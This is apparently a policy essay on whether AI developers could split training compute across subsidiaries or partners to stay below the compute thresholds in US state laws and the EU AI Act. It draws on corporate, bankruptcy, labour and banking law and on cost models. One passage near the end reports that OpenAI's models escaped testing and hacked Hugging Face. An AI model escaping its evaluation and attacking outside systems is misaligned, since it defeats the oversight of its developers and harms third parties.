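California and New York define a frontier developer by two conditions. The person must have "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and must also have used, or intend to use, enough compute on that model to meet the threshold. The second condition adds little when one company does all the training, but it could matter a great deal when subsidiaries split the work. If four subsidiaries each contribute 0.75×10^26 FLOP to one model, the total of 3×10^26 FLOP clearly makes it a frontier model, but on a literal reading none of the four used enough compute to be its frontier developer.

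The second step makes sense if lawmakers meant it to protect companies that make small changes to other people's models. A start-up that uses 10^23 FLOP to adapt a frontier model has arguably trained a frontier model, but with only a thousandth of the threshold amount. Without the second step, it might have to publish reports as if it had built the whole model.

The parent could be held responsible under the word "initiated" if it orders, plans and pays for the run, since that is initiating it in the ordinary sense. It has then also arguably used all 3×10^26 FLOP, even if its subsidiaries own the chips. Developers often rent chips from cloud companies, and it is natural to say that the customer directing the training uses them. The argument is weaker if the parent only owns shares and the subsidiaries' managers arrange the run among themselves. The Supreme Court drew a similar line for polluting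 facilities in *Bestfoods*.

The New York and Illinois laws offer another way to count the subsidiaries together, because they define a "person" to include a company, a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". Four subsidiaries that carry out one training plan fit the last description well. Together they have used 3×10^26 FLOP, so the group would be a frontier developer even if no member were one. The laws do not specify which member would then have to publish the reports. California's law does not define "person" in its definitions section, so a regulator there would have to find support for this reading elsewhere.

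A company could reply that lawmakers deliberately left out affiliates' compute, since they included affiliates' revenue in the same list of definitions. This argument has some force in California. It has less in New York and Illinois, where the broad definition of a person has much the same effect as a rule combining affiliates' compute. A court might also hesitate to accept that a model could be covered by the law and have no responsible developer.

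Illinois words the second step differently. A frontier developer there is someone who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. This seems to refer to all the compute used for the model, not one person's share of it. If so, each of the four subsidiaries could be a frontier developer, and the start-up that made a small change might be one too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the thresholds of the three laws "materially identical". That is fair for a developer that trains alone, but the difference in wording could decide a case about a split run.

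New York may be able to settle the question without a new statute because the office that administers the RAISE Act can adopt rules to implement it. That office has opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Later training by another company

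The American laws count the compute used for later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose company A trains a model with 0.8×10^26 FLOP and publishes its weights, and an unrelated company B trains it further with 0.4×10^26 FLOP. Company A's total stays at 0.8×10^26 FLOP, because A did not do the further training.

The total for B's version depends on whether the "original training run" counts when another company performed it. If it does, the total is 1.2×10^26 FLOP and B's model is a frontier model; if not, the total is only 0.4×10^26. The broader reading seems better, because a frontier model is defined by the compute used to train it, regardless of who supplied it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* likewise describes the count as covering the original run and any material modifications, with no distinction based on who performed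 them.

In California and New York, the broader reading may still leave B without duties because B used only 0.4×10^26 FLOP, in which case the model would be a frontier model but neither company would be a frontier developer. The two companies also did not act in concert, since A only published its weights. Illinois's wording is more likely to cover B. Under the European guidelines, B would become a provider because it added half as much compute as A had used, which exceeds the one-third threshold.

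Handing a model from one company to another within a corporate group triggers few duties. In New York, passing a frontier model to a third party mainly for further development does not count as deployment, and Illinois has a similar exception. Subsidiaries could therefore pass along an unfinished model without publishing a report each time. But a large frontier developer must renew its registration whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, so a transfer between registered affiliates would leave a record with the state.

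The American laws do not now mention distillation. The original version of New York's law covered a smaller "student" model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on transferring capabilities to it from a frontier "teacher" model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law drops this rule, and its definition does not add the teacher's compute to the student's. A group that trains its own teacher with 3×10^26 FLOP gains little from this omission, because the teacher is a frontier model even if the group never releases it.

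### The example group under each law

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the table also includes a group with a tenth of the original group's compute, 3×10^25 FLOP in total and 0.75×10^25 for each subsidiary. The entries on who owes the duties under the American laws are unconfirmed interpretations.

| Law | One model, trained in turn | One model, trained at the same time | Four separate models |
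|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, original group | Above; whoever places the model on the market owes the duties | Same | Each above, at 7.5 times the threshold |
| EU AI Act, group with a tenth of the compute | Above; whoever places the model on the market owes the duties | Same | Each below, though the Commission could designate one |
| California SB 53 | Model above; the parent owes the duties if it directed the run, but on a literal reading perhaps nobody does | Same | Each below |
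| New York RAISE Act | Model above; the parent, or the companies acting in concert, owe the duties | Same | Each below |
| Illinois SB 315 | Model above; the parent, the companies acting in concert and perhaps each subsidiary owe the duties | Same | Each below |

The totals are the same whether the four subsidiaries train the model in turn or at the same time, but the model crosses the American threshold at different points. If they train in turn, it crosses a third of the way through the second subsidiary's share, so the model that the first subsidiary hands over is not yet a frontier model. If they train at the same time, it crosses once each has done 0.25×10^26 FLOP. The result for training in turn is slightly less certain because it depends on counting another company's earlier training.

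In the American states, the group's revenue does not affect how the four separate models are treated. The $500 million test only separates large frontier developers from other frontier developers, so a group with $50 billion in revenue and no frontier model has no duties under these laws. Even if the subsidiaries count as one person because they act in concert, their models remain separate.

This result holds only if the models share no training. Suppose the group first trains a common model with 0.6×10^26 FLOP, and then each of the four subsidiaries uses another 0.6×10^26 to develop its own version, so that the group's total is again 3×10^26. If the original run counts regardless of who performed it, each version counts as 1.2×10^26 FLOP and exceeds the threshold. The EU counts the compute used to train existing weights in the same way. Sharing a starting point can therefore put a group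 over a per-model threshold that it would have stayed under by training four models from scratch with the same total compute.

### Partners and developers with little revenue

Suppose four independent companies, each with $200 million in revenue, train one model together, each contributing 0.75×10^26 FLOP. Because they are not affiliates, the ordinary test does not combine their revenues. New York or Illinois could treat them as one person acting in concert, which would make that person a frontier developer. It is unclear whether that person would also be a large frontier developer. The companies' revenues total $800 million, but the laws do not establish that the members of such a group are its affiliates or that their revenue counts as the group's own.

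A joint venture raises a similar problem because whether the partners are its affiliates depends on control, and the definitions don't specify what percentage of ownership amounts to control. Two companies that each own half of the venture might both deny controlling it. In California, partners could also argue that none of them used enough compute to be a frontier developer.

In a partnership, the EU's duties fall on the provider. If a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it and places the model on the market, the European Commission usually treats the consortium's coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case, and sometimes the provider may be the consortium itself. The EU's duties do not depend on the partners' combined revenue.

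A single company can also avoid the heavier American duties by having low revenue. A start-up that has raised $5 billion but had only $100 million in revenue last year could train a model with 3×10^26 FLOP and remain an ordinary frontier developer. It would have to publish the basic report and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. In New York and Illinois, the general penalty provisions apply only to large frontier developers.

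New York's original law would have treated this start-up differently, because it defined large developers by their spending on compute. A developer had to have spent at least $100 million in total and more than $5 million on a single frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The switch to revenue helps young companies that spend heavily before they sell much, but it doesn't reward splitting, because the law counts a subsidiary's revenue together with its parent's.

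New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to disclose who owns them. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of at least 5%, which would help an authority recognise several companies as parts of one group. But a subsidiary that relies on the narrow reading, and concludes that it used too little compute to be a frontier developer, would not file this disclosure.

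## Counting the whole corporate group as one

Lawmakers could also apply a threshold to the developer as a whole, adding up the compute used by all companies under common control. Unlike per-model counting, this would cover a group whose four smaller models are dangerous when used together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should target the developer. They devote only a paragraph and four footnotes to which companies count as one developer, although whether splitting training across subsidiaries avoids a threshold depends on that.

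### Why regulate the developer

Some dangers of frontier AI do not come from any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a developer that guards a powerful algorithm so carelessly that a foreign adversary steals it, and one that fails to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems. Other dangers come from several models at once. A developer's most capable model might be able to act on its own but lack secret knowledge about biological weapons that a much weaker model has. A rule applied to each model separately could miss the risk of the two working together.

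Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that dozens of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model, and that regulators should not assume they are less dangerous just because each took less compute to train. That is a reason to count the example group's four separate models together, which no law in force does.

Compute is also getting harder to count. If a developer uses a large model to find a better design and then trains a small model with that design, lawmakers have to decide whether the large model's compute counts towards the small one's. They also have to decide whether all use of a model that keeps learning after its release counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer such questions differently, so the law could cover a model in one state but not in another.

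Their sample trigger of $1 billion a year in research and development spending avoids these questions, but it can count the same dollar twice when affiliates pay each other, a problem that doesn't arise when adding up operations. Suppose one subsidiary pays another $300 million to use its chips, and the second spends that $300 million on buying and powering them. Their combined expenses are $600 million, although the group has spent only $300 million. To prevent this, accountants cancel internal payments when they prepare a group's consolidated accounts. A spending trigger needs the same adjustment, even if nobody is trying to avoid the trigger.

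Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect frontier companies to change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would have to revise the trigger less often. They compare AI with banking and insurance, where American regulators mostly supervise firms, because products change quickly and a failure inside a firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators instead approve individual products, which do not usually become more dangerous after leaving the factory. As an intermediate step, they suggest that training a single model with 10^26 FLOP could bring all of a developer's risky activities under regulation, including those unrelated to that model.

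A high spending trigger would miss dangerous models that are cheap to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, their approach would not be enough, and they have no good answer to that.

### Looking through the corporate form

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the objection that a developer could "parcel out R&D expenses" among several companies by citing techniques from corporate, bankruptcy, labour and banking law. But in two of the cases they cite, the court refused to disregard the separation between the companies, which weakens their reply.

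One of these refusals concerned veil piercing, which lets a company's creditors recover from its owners. A New York taxi ran down John Walkovszky. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company had two cabs and apparently carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance on each. According to Walkovszky, the companies shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. In *Walkovszky v Carlton*, Fuld (1966) wrote for New York's highest court that these facts did not make Carlton personally liable, even though the owners had "deliberately split up" the fleet. He added that if the minimum insurance was too low, the legislature would have to raise it.

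The court said all ten companies could still be liable for the accident if they really ran a single business, because a court can hold a larger enterprise responsible without reaching its shareholders. In an earlier case, New York judges had held a company responsible in this way when it put its name on its affiliates' taxis and serviced, repaired and dispatched them. This would help a regulator who wants to add up subsidiaries' compute, since the regulator does not need the shareholders' money.

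The dissenting judge, Keating, relied on *Anderson v. Abbott*, a 1944 Supreme Court case that resembles the compute problem more closely. A federal statute had made shareholders of a national bank liable for its debts up to the face value of their shares. Some shareholders moved their shares into a holding company that could not afford to pay. They had acted in good faith, but the Court still held them liable. It reasoned that an intermediate company must not defeat the policy of a statute, "whether that was the aim or only the result of the arrangement". A judge who followed *Anderson* could count the example group's four subsidiaries as one, while a judge who followed *Walkovszky* could answer that the legislature chose a threshold per company and that each company is below it.

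In bankruptcy, a court can merge the assets and debts of related companies, a remedy called substantive consolidation. Owens Corning, an American manufacturer, borrowed $2 billion from a group of banks in 1997, with guarantees from several subsidiaries, and went bankrupt in 2000 as asbestos claims mounted. A lower court ordered the companies merged, but the Third Circuit reversed that order in *In re Owens Corning* (2005). Under the ruling, courts can consolidate companies only if they ignored their own separateness so badly that creditors treated them as one, or if their affairs are so entangled that separating them would hurt every creditor. Owens Corning's subsidiaries kept their own records, and each existed for a reason, such as tax, regulation or limiting liability. Most well-run corporate groups would also avoid consolidation under this test.

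The court called consolidation a last resort because it can take money from creditors who relied on a particular company's assets. Adding up four subsidiaries' compute takes nothing from their creditors, so lawmakers have less reason for caution. But a regulator could not rely on this bankruptcy doctrine to combine the subsidiaries' compute.

Labour law is a closer parallel because it has size thresholds. The main federal laws against discrimination at work exempt employers with fewer than 15 employees, or 20 for age discrimination, as the Seventh Circuit explained in *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999). Courts had traditionally counted affiliates' employees together if the companies formed an integrated enterprise, a test with four factors: interrelated operations, common ownership, common management and centralised control of personnel (Mondaq, 2001).

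In *Papa*, the Seventh Circuit abandoned this test as too uncertain. It now combines affiliates if the usual conditions for veil piercing exist, if the parent directed the discrimination, or if an enterprise split itself into companies below the minimum "for the express purpose of avoiding liability" (*Smith v. Fusion Medical Spa*, N.D. Ill. 2011). Common ownership is not enough for the court to combine companies. Shawe Rosenthal's *Shared Services Does Not Necessarily Make Affiliated Companies a Single Title VII Employer* reports that in 2020 the court refused to combine a used-car dealer with its sister dealerships, although all five dealerships had the same majority owner and bought management services from another of that owner's companies. According to the court, the dealer fell below the 15-employee minimum alone but exceeded it together with the others.

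The express-purpose rule would cover the example group if it had created its subsidiaries to stay under a compute threshold. But the authority would have to prove that motive, and Owens Corning's structure suggests that a group can easily give other reasons for having subsidiaries.

Bank regulators can establish that a company controls a bank without proving a motive. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite for its common control test, a company controls a bank if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a company with a smaller stake has a controlling influence over the bank's management. The common control test applies as soon as the relationship exists, whereas veil piercing and bankruptcy consolidation usually come up after someone has lost money. Common control is therefore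 the best fit for duties that have to begin before any harm occurs, such as publishing a safety framework.

### Writing the group into the law

Lawmakers could adopt a common control test by adding a few words. If Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger counted a developer's spending together with that of its affiliates, as state laws already do with revenue, a group spending $3.2 billion a year would exceed the trigger no matter how many companies it had.

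The proof that an exemption rewards splitting would then apply to groups instead of companies. Two developers that are not under common control can both stay below a threshold that a single developer with their combined total would exceed. The definition of control therefore determines how much control an owner must give up before splitting lowers the burden.

A broad definition has a drawback too, since it can count independent companies as one group. Suppose an investment fund has 25% of the votes in each of two start-ups, and each start-up spends $600 million a year on AI. Under the bank test, the fund controls both, so their spending is added together and exceeds $1 billion, even though they may be competitors that share nothing. Lawmakers could let such companies show that they operate independently.

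In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose standards for adding up the cost and compute that go into an AI model. Their definition of a developer can extend beyond common ownership to include several legal entities "in formal partnership". They chose this definition to close loopholes for companies that formally collaborate on a single model.

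The definition matters because Casper and colleagues would generally not count the compute behind models that a developer obtains free from others. That compute is often impossible to determine, and anyone can use such models anyway. A company that adds 0.4×10^26 FLOP to another company's published model of 0.8×10^26 would count only its own 0.4×10^26. If the two had a contract to divide the work, they would be one developer. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count models the same developer released recently, for instance in the previous six months, so if the first model were that recent, the total would be 1.2×10^26.

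They acknowledge that this depends on a contractual agreement between the companies. They focus on collaboration on one model, so their definition also does not settle how to treat partners that each train their own models.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" with special duties if it passes several thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13 forbids companies from dividing their services by contractual, commercial, technical or other means to get around these thresholds, and the European Commission can still designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper. The Act also treats all companies under common control as one undertaking.

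An AI law could combine the two rules in the same way. A common-control rule would cover ordinary corporate groups whether or not they meant to avoid the threshold. A ban on splitting could also cover partners outside the group if the authority showed that they had divided their work for that purpose.

### What consolidation has achieved in finance

Consolidation removes the gain that Galichon identified. Haier, Molchanov and Schmutz (2015), in *Intragroup transfers, intragroup diversification and their risk assessment*, describe the consolidated test for insurers. The supervisor adds up the net assets each company might have in a year's time and assesses the total as if it belonged to one legal entity. This is the default under the EU's Solvency II rules and, since July 2015, under Switzerland's.

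Haier and colleagues point out that the test assumes money can move freely within the group. Suppose one insurer ends the year with $60 million to spare and its sister company is $50 million short. Together they are solvent, with $10 million to spare. But policyholders have claims on a particular company, not on the group, so the second insurer's customers lose $50 million unless the first sends the money, which may be impossible in a crisis. Adding up training compute across subsidiaries requires no such assumption, because the subsidiaries have already performed the operations.

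Weber gives three reasons why consolidation may not be enough to fix a VaR rule. First, supervisors may be unable to reach every company, because a rule that rewards splitting encourages insurers to build networks that lie partly outside Europe and that the law does not classify as groups. Second, firms without a common owner can split risks in a similar way by trading them with one another. Third, a consolidated balance sheet does not reflect a group's option to let a single subsidiary fail. The group can first move assets out of the subsidiary, then leave its creditors unpaid. Weber concludes that companies whose capital is assessed together should also be liable together.

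For AI, the problem of failing subsidiaries affects enforcement more than the counting of compute. The group's total compute determines whether duties apply, but some company has to perform them and pay for any breach. If that company has few assets, a fine or a claim for damages may go unpaid, much as Walkovszky could not count on a company with two cabs to cover his injuries. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the parent responsible or the whole group jointly liable.

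A group under group-wide supervision can also respond to regulation by moving resources between its companies. Cetorelli and Kundu (2026), in *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm*, studied American bank holding companies after the stricter Basel III capital rules took effect in 2015. The rules raised capital requirements for the banks in each group but not for affiliates such as brokers and consumer lenders. Bank subsidiaries built up 5 to 8 percentage points more excess capital than comparable stand-alone banks. The groups' total equity did not change, because the parents had taken the money from their other subsidiaries.

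To isolate the effect of corporate structure, Cetorelli and Kundu compared banking groups from states that had opened up to interstate banking at different times. Groups based in states that opened early had longer to build complex structures. For each additional year a group had, its banks gained about three-quarters of a percentage point more excess capital after 2015, while the effect on the whole group was essentially zero, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Basel III Changes Where Capital Sits* (2026). The parent's investment in its banks rose by 2.28 percentage points of group equity, and its investment in other subsidiaries fell by 2.64 points. Those subsidiaries also paid the parent higher dividends, and the banks kept more of their earnings.

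The banks became safer, but their affiliates held less capital and moved into riskier lending. UCLA Anderson Review's *Bank Holding Companies Meet Higher Capital Requirements By Weakening Their Nonbank Subsidiaries* explains that a parent has no legal duty to rescue such an affiliate, though investors often expect it to. If the affiliates lost 5% of their assets and the parent restored their capital to 40% of assets, Cetorelli and Kundu estimate that the average group would use 18% of its excess capital and that 4% of groups would use all of it.

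This differs from the VaR division because the groups' total capital did not fall. Liberty Street Economics also finds no sign that they took more risk overall. For AI, the study is a warning against counting a group together but placing the duties on only one of its companies. The subsidiary that trains the models might follow strict security rules while an affiliate that stores the group's algorithms has no duties. If lawmakers want to regulate everything a developer does, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, the duties also have to cover the whole group.

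### Where the group ends

A joint venture can belong to two groups at once. Suppose companies A and B each spend $600 million a year on AI and each own half of a venture that spends another $300 million. Under the 25% test, both control the venture, so the venture and its affiliates spend $1.5 billion, which is above Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger. But A and B are not affiliates of each other, because neither controls the other and nobody controls both. A and its affiliates therefore spend only $900 million, as do B and its affiliates. Only the venture would owe the duties, even if A and B had most of the staff and chips. If the venture had five equal owners, each would hold 20%, and none would control it unless a regulator found that an owner had a controlling influence.

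In a spin-off, a parent distributes its shares in a subsidiary to its own shareholders, so the two companies have the same owners at first but neither controls the other. A founder with 30% of the votes in the parent would normally have 30% in the new company too, and would control both under the bank test. If no shareholder had that much influence, the two companies would probably count as separate developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, so the parent would remain subject to the law for a while. The new company would have no spending record at first, unless lawmakers assigned it a share of the parent's.

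Foreign affiliates are easier to count than to regulate. A state can include a sister company in Singapore when it calculates a domestic developer's total compute, but it may struggle to obtain that company's records or collect a fine from it. If the group sells its model in the state, the authorities can usually take action against the seller. They have less power over a model that a foreign affiliate trains and uses only abroad.

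Some American restrictions on Chinese companies do not extend to their foreign subsidiaries. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing* (2026), OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's military. Export controls on AI did not prohibit this. The Atlantic Council compares this to spyware vendors setting up subsidiaries abroad to get around export restrictions, and recommends regulating subsidiaries, resellers and investors together. The case concerns access to finished models, so it is evidence that a rule can miss subsidiaries, but not of how developers would respond to a training threshold.

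Independent laboratories that cooperate by contract are the hardest to include. If they train one model together, Casper and colleagues' definition covers them, and so might the New York and Illinois provisions on persons acting in concert. If each trains its own model, lawmakers would have to decide which contracts make several companies count as one developer. Counting every contract would group together rivals that merely rent chips from the same cloud company. Counting only agreements to share model weights or unpublished training methods would avoid this but leave out looser cooperation.

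### A small number of developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan also answer the objection about splitting by arguing that, with so few frontier developers, a bad-faith attempt to evade the law would be particularly obvious. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, judge that authorities could probably detect split training from cloud providers' records.

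A frontier developer would find it hard to divide itself into several companies unnoticed, but an obvious split can still be lawful. An authority that notices a split therefore also needs a law that lets it count the companies together. New York's highest court accepted that the owners had deliberately divided the taxi fleet and still ruled for Carlton. Bank holding companies moved their equity while filing the regulatory reports that Cetorelli and Kundu later used to trace it.

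Such a law would be easier to enforce because there are few developers. An agency responsible for ten of them could examine each one's ownership and contracts and decide difficult cases individually, as the Federal Reserve does when it considers whether an investor has a controlling influence over a bank.

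## Whether a developer would gain by splitting

Even where the law allows a developer to split training across subsidiaries, the developer gains only if the split saves more than it costs. A bank that lowers its capital requirement can lend or invest the capital it frees, and a bank with larger risks can free more. A developer that stays under a compute threshold saves only the cost of complying with the threshold's duties, which is about the same whether its model would otherwise exceed the threshold by 10% or a hundredfold.

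AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the American laws as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. A developer that already tests its models for its own reasons would save little by escaping such a law, because it would still pay for the tests.

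### Costs that grow with the number of subsidiaries

If *c*(*N*) is the charge that Galichon suggests for a group with *N* subsidiaries, management would

minimise VaR*α*(*X*₁) + … + VaR*α*(*X*_N) + *c*(*N*).

The cost *c* can also include ordinary overheads.

In the running example, a firm with *N* subsidiaries needs 100 − 5*N* million dollars of capital, which costs 8% a year more than borrowing. Suppose the regulator also charges the firm $20,000 × *N*² a year. As a single company, the firm pays about $7.6 million a year, nearly all of it for capital. With twenty subsidiaries it pays $8 million, all of it to the regulator. Ten subsidiaries is the cheapest option, at $6 million. If the losses were ten times as large, each new subsidiary would save $4 million a year in capital costs and the firm would create all twenty, so the charge has to grow with the firm's risk to keep its effect.

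Liebrich and Svindland (2018), in *Risk Sharing for Capital Requirements with Multidimensional Security Markets*, prove that if the cost of adding subsidiaries grows without limit, some finite number of them is best. This is because, under their assumptions, splitting can lower the requirement only by a limited amount. The theorem covers convex risk measures, under which a weighted average of two positions never needs more capital than the same weighted average of their separate requirements. VaR is not convex, but the same reasoning applies in Galichon's setting because the requirement there cannot fall below zero.

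Without such costs, a firm may have no reason to stop splitting. Liebrich and Svindland cite work by Tsanakas on convex risk measures, under which doubling a position can more than double its capital requirement. In that case, splitting the position lowers the total requirement, and splitting it again usually lowers it further.

The best number of subsidiaries is easier to find for a compute threshold than for a value-at-risk capital rule. The group saves nothing until every subsidiary is below the threshold, and after that more subsidiaries only add cost. The group therefore does best either as one company or with just enough subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold.

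### A worked example

Let *K* be the yearly cost of complying with the duties and *s* the yearly cost of each extra subsidiary. Splitting into *n* companies saves *K* and costs (*n* − 1) × *s*, so it pays only if

(*n* − 1) × *s* < *K*.

Suppose *K* is $10 million and *s* is $2 million. With four subsidiaries, the example group spends $6 million to save $10 million, a gain of $4 million a year. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would need 30 subsidiaries, which would cost $58 million, so it would do better to comply.

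The table shows the most a group could pay for each extra subsidiary and still break even. The firm under VaR uses 21 subsidiaries to remove its whole requirement. The developer uses the fewest subsidiaries needed to keep each one from exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

| Size of the group | VaR firm: yearly saving | VaR firm: most it can pay per extra subsidiary | Developer: yearly saving | Developer: most it can pay per extra subsidiary |
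|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses up to $100 million; 3×10^26 FLOP | $7.6 million | $380,000 | $10 million | $5 million |
| Ten times larger | $76 million | $3.8 million | $10 million | $345,000 |
| A hundred times larger | $760 million | $38 million | $10 million | $33,000 |

The VaR firm's saving grows with its losses, while the developer has to spread the same $10 million over more and more companies. If compliance costs grew in proportion to compute, the developer's break-even figure would stay above $3 million.

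The inequality leaves out the cost of dividing the training itself, which may be the largest cost. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and the chip runs at 40% of its rated speed, a training run of 3×10^26 FLOP costs about $420 million. For a group that makes one such run a year, wasting 1% of the compute would cancel the $4 million gain. Training one model at four distant sites could take about 30% more compute, which would cost $125 million. The group could avoid that loss by keeping all the chips in one building, but existing laws would still count all the compute used to train the model.

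Legal uncertainty lowers the expected gain further. On a literal reading of California's law, four subsidiaries that train one model together might all escape the duties, but no court has accepted that reading. If the group puts the chance that a court would accept it at 50%, the expected saving is $5 million, less than the $6 million that the subsidiaries cost.

Low fines also make a split less attractive. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, so a developer that cared only about money might risk the fine rather than spend $6 million on subsidiaries, although a violation can have other costs, such as further fines and lost customers.

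A developer might still split to save a small amount. The Japanese groups split for far smaller sums, although their businesses were often easier to divide. A large developer may already own several subsidiaries, so *s* could be close to zero. The decision would then depend almost entirely on how dividing the training affects the model.

Large developers have recently asked for stricter rules, which is some evidence that they do not find the current ones very burdensome. OpenAI opposed California's law but asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law had not covered that incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has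 urged lawmakers to lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, 2026).

Such requests can also serve a company's interests. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs could impose costs on smaller developers and so help better-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Developers also disagree more when the duties are heavier. Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports.

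### Falling below the threshold without a split

A developer can also get under a compute threshold by using less compute, which it already has reason to do. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* made this point in April 2024 by comparing AI with banking. American law regulates banks partly by size, which distorts their incentives, but companies generally still want to grow. Compute, however, is a cost that companies already want to cut, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to cut it.

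In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the strongest evidence so far that this matters at the frontier. Most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less, and the count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

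Anthropic as a whole may still exceed the American threshold, since one model above 10^26 FLOP is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the statement is compatible with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than that. He considered a case where Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and newer methods made training about three times as efficient. A developer could then reach the same level with 10^26 FLOP, which does not exceed the threshold. The example group would then stay within the threshold without splitting up, and its single model would be as good as the one it wanted.

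Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI explains how researchers can separate this from the effect of larger training runs. They combine the trend in models' capabilities with data on the compute used to train them, then estimate how much of the improvement came from each. At sixfold a year, a developer that cuts its compute to a tenth makes up the difference in *t* years, where

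6^*t* = 10, so *t* ≈ 1.3.

The threefold cut that the example group needs takes about seven months.

Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects several, including threefold a year, fourfold a year, and a halving of the required compute every eight months. At these rates, making up a tenfold cut in compute would take 1.7 to 2.2 years. Davidson (2026) adds in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help less in small training runs. In his invented example, one method makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A developer that trained with less compute would lose part of such a gain, so 1.3 years is probably too short.

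Waiting also has a drawback, because competitors improve in the meantime. A developer that matches last year's best model with a tenth of the compute avoids the threshold but may no longer be at the frontier.

A developer could also avoid the threshold by letting a small model compute for longer when it answers. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), however, the gains level off, and a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation without substantial further research.

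### Whether training runs cluster below the thresholds

If developers were adjusting their training to avoid the thresholds, reported runs should bunch just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, as the sales of Japanese companies did below the tax limit. There is no published evidence that they do. The Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are not evidence of avoidance, because many of them used far less than that and Anthropic was asking for a lower threshold.

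The lack of evidence for such bunching is weak reassurance, since it would be hard to detect. Onji could compare thousands of Japanese companies, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. They rarely publish how much compute they use, and outside estimates can be far off. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3×10^26 FLOP and, after Kaplan's disclosure, considered a quarter of that figure. With errors of that size, nobody outside the company could tell a run of 0.9×10^26 FLOP from one of 1.1×10^26.

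### Duties that would make splitting worthwhile

A law that delayed models or limited training would give developers a stronger reason to split. Suppose a licensing procedure keeps a model that would earn $5 billion a year off the market for three months. The delay costs the developer $1.25 billion, enough to pay for more than 600 extra subsidiaries at $2 million each. Wasting 30% of the compute in a $420 million training run would also be worthwhile to avoid the delay.

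A fixed cap on each company's compute would be the rule most like a capital requirement. Every operation the cap prevented would have some value to the developer, so the gain from splitting would grow with the amount of compute the group wanted to use. If each legal entity could use at most 10^27 FLOP a year, for instance, four subsidiaries could together use four times as much as one.

Lawmakers are now considering rules this burdensome. California's SB 27, introduced in early December 2026, would limit the share of its compute that a very large developer may use for frontier AI research and development, and would make the developer wait before using a new model in that work. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Fines could reach the greater of $1 million or a percentage of worldwide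 revenue, for each violation and each day. Another California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

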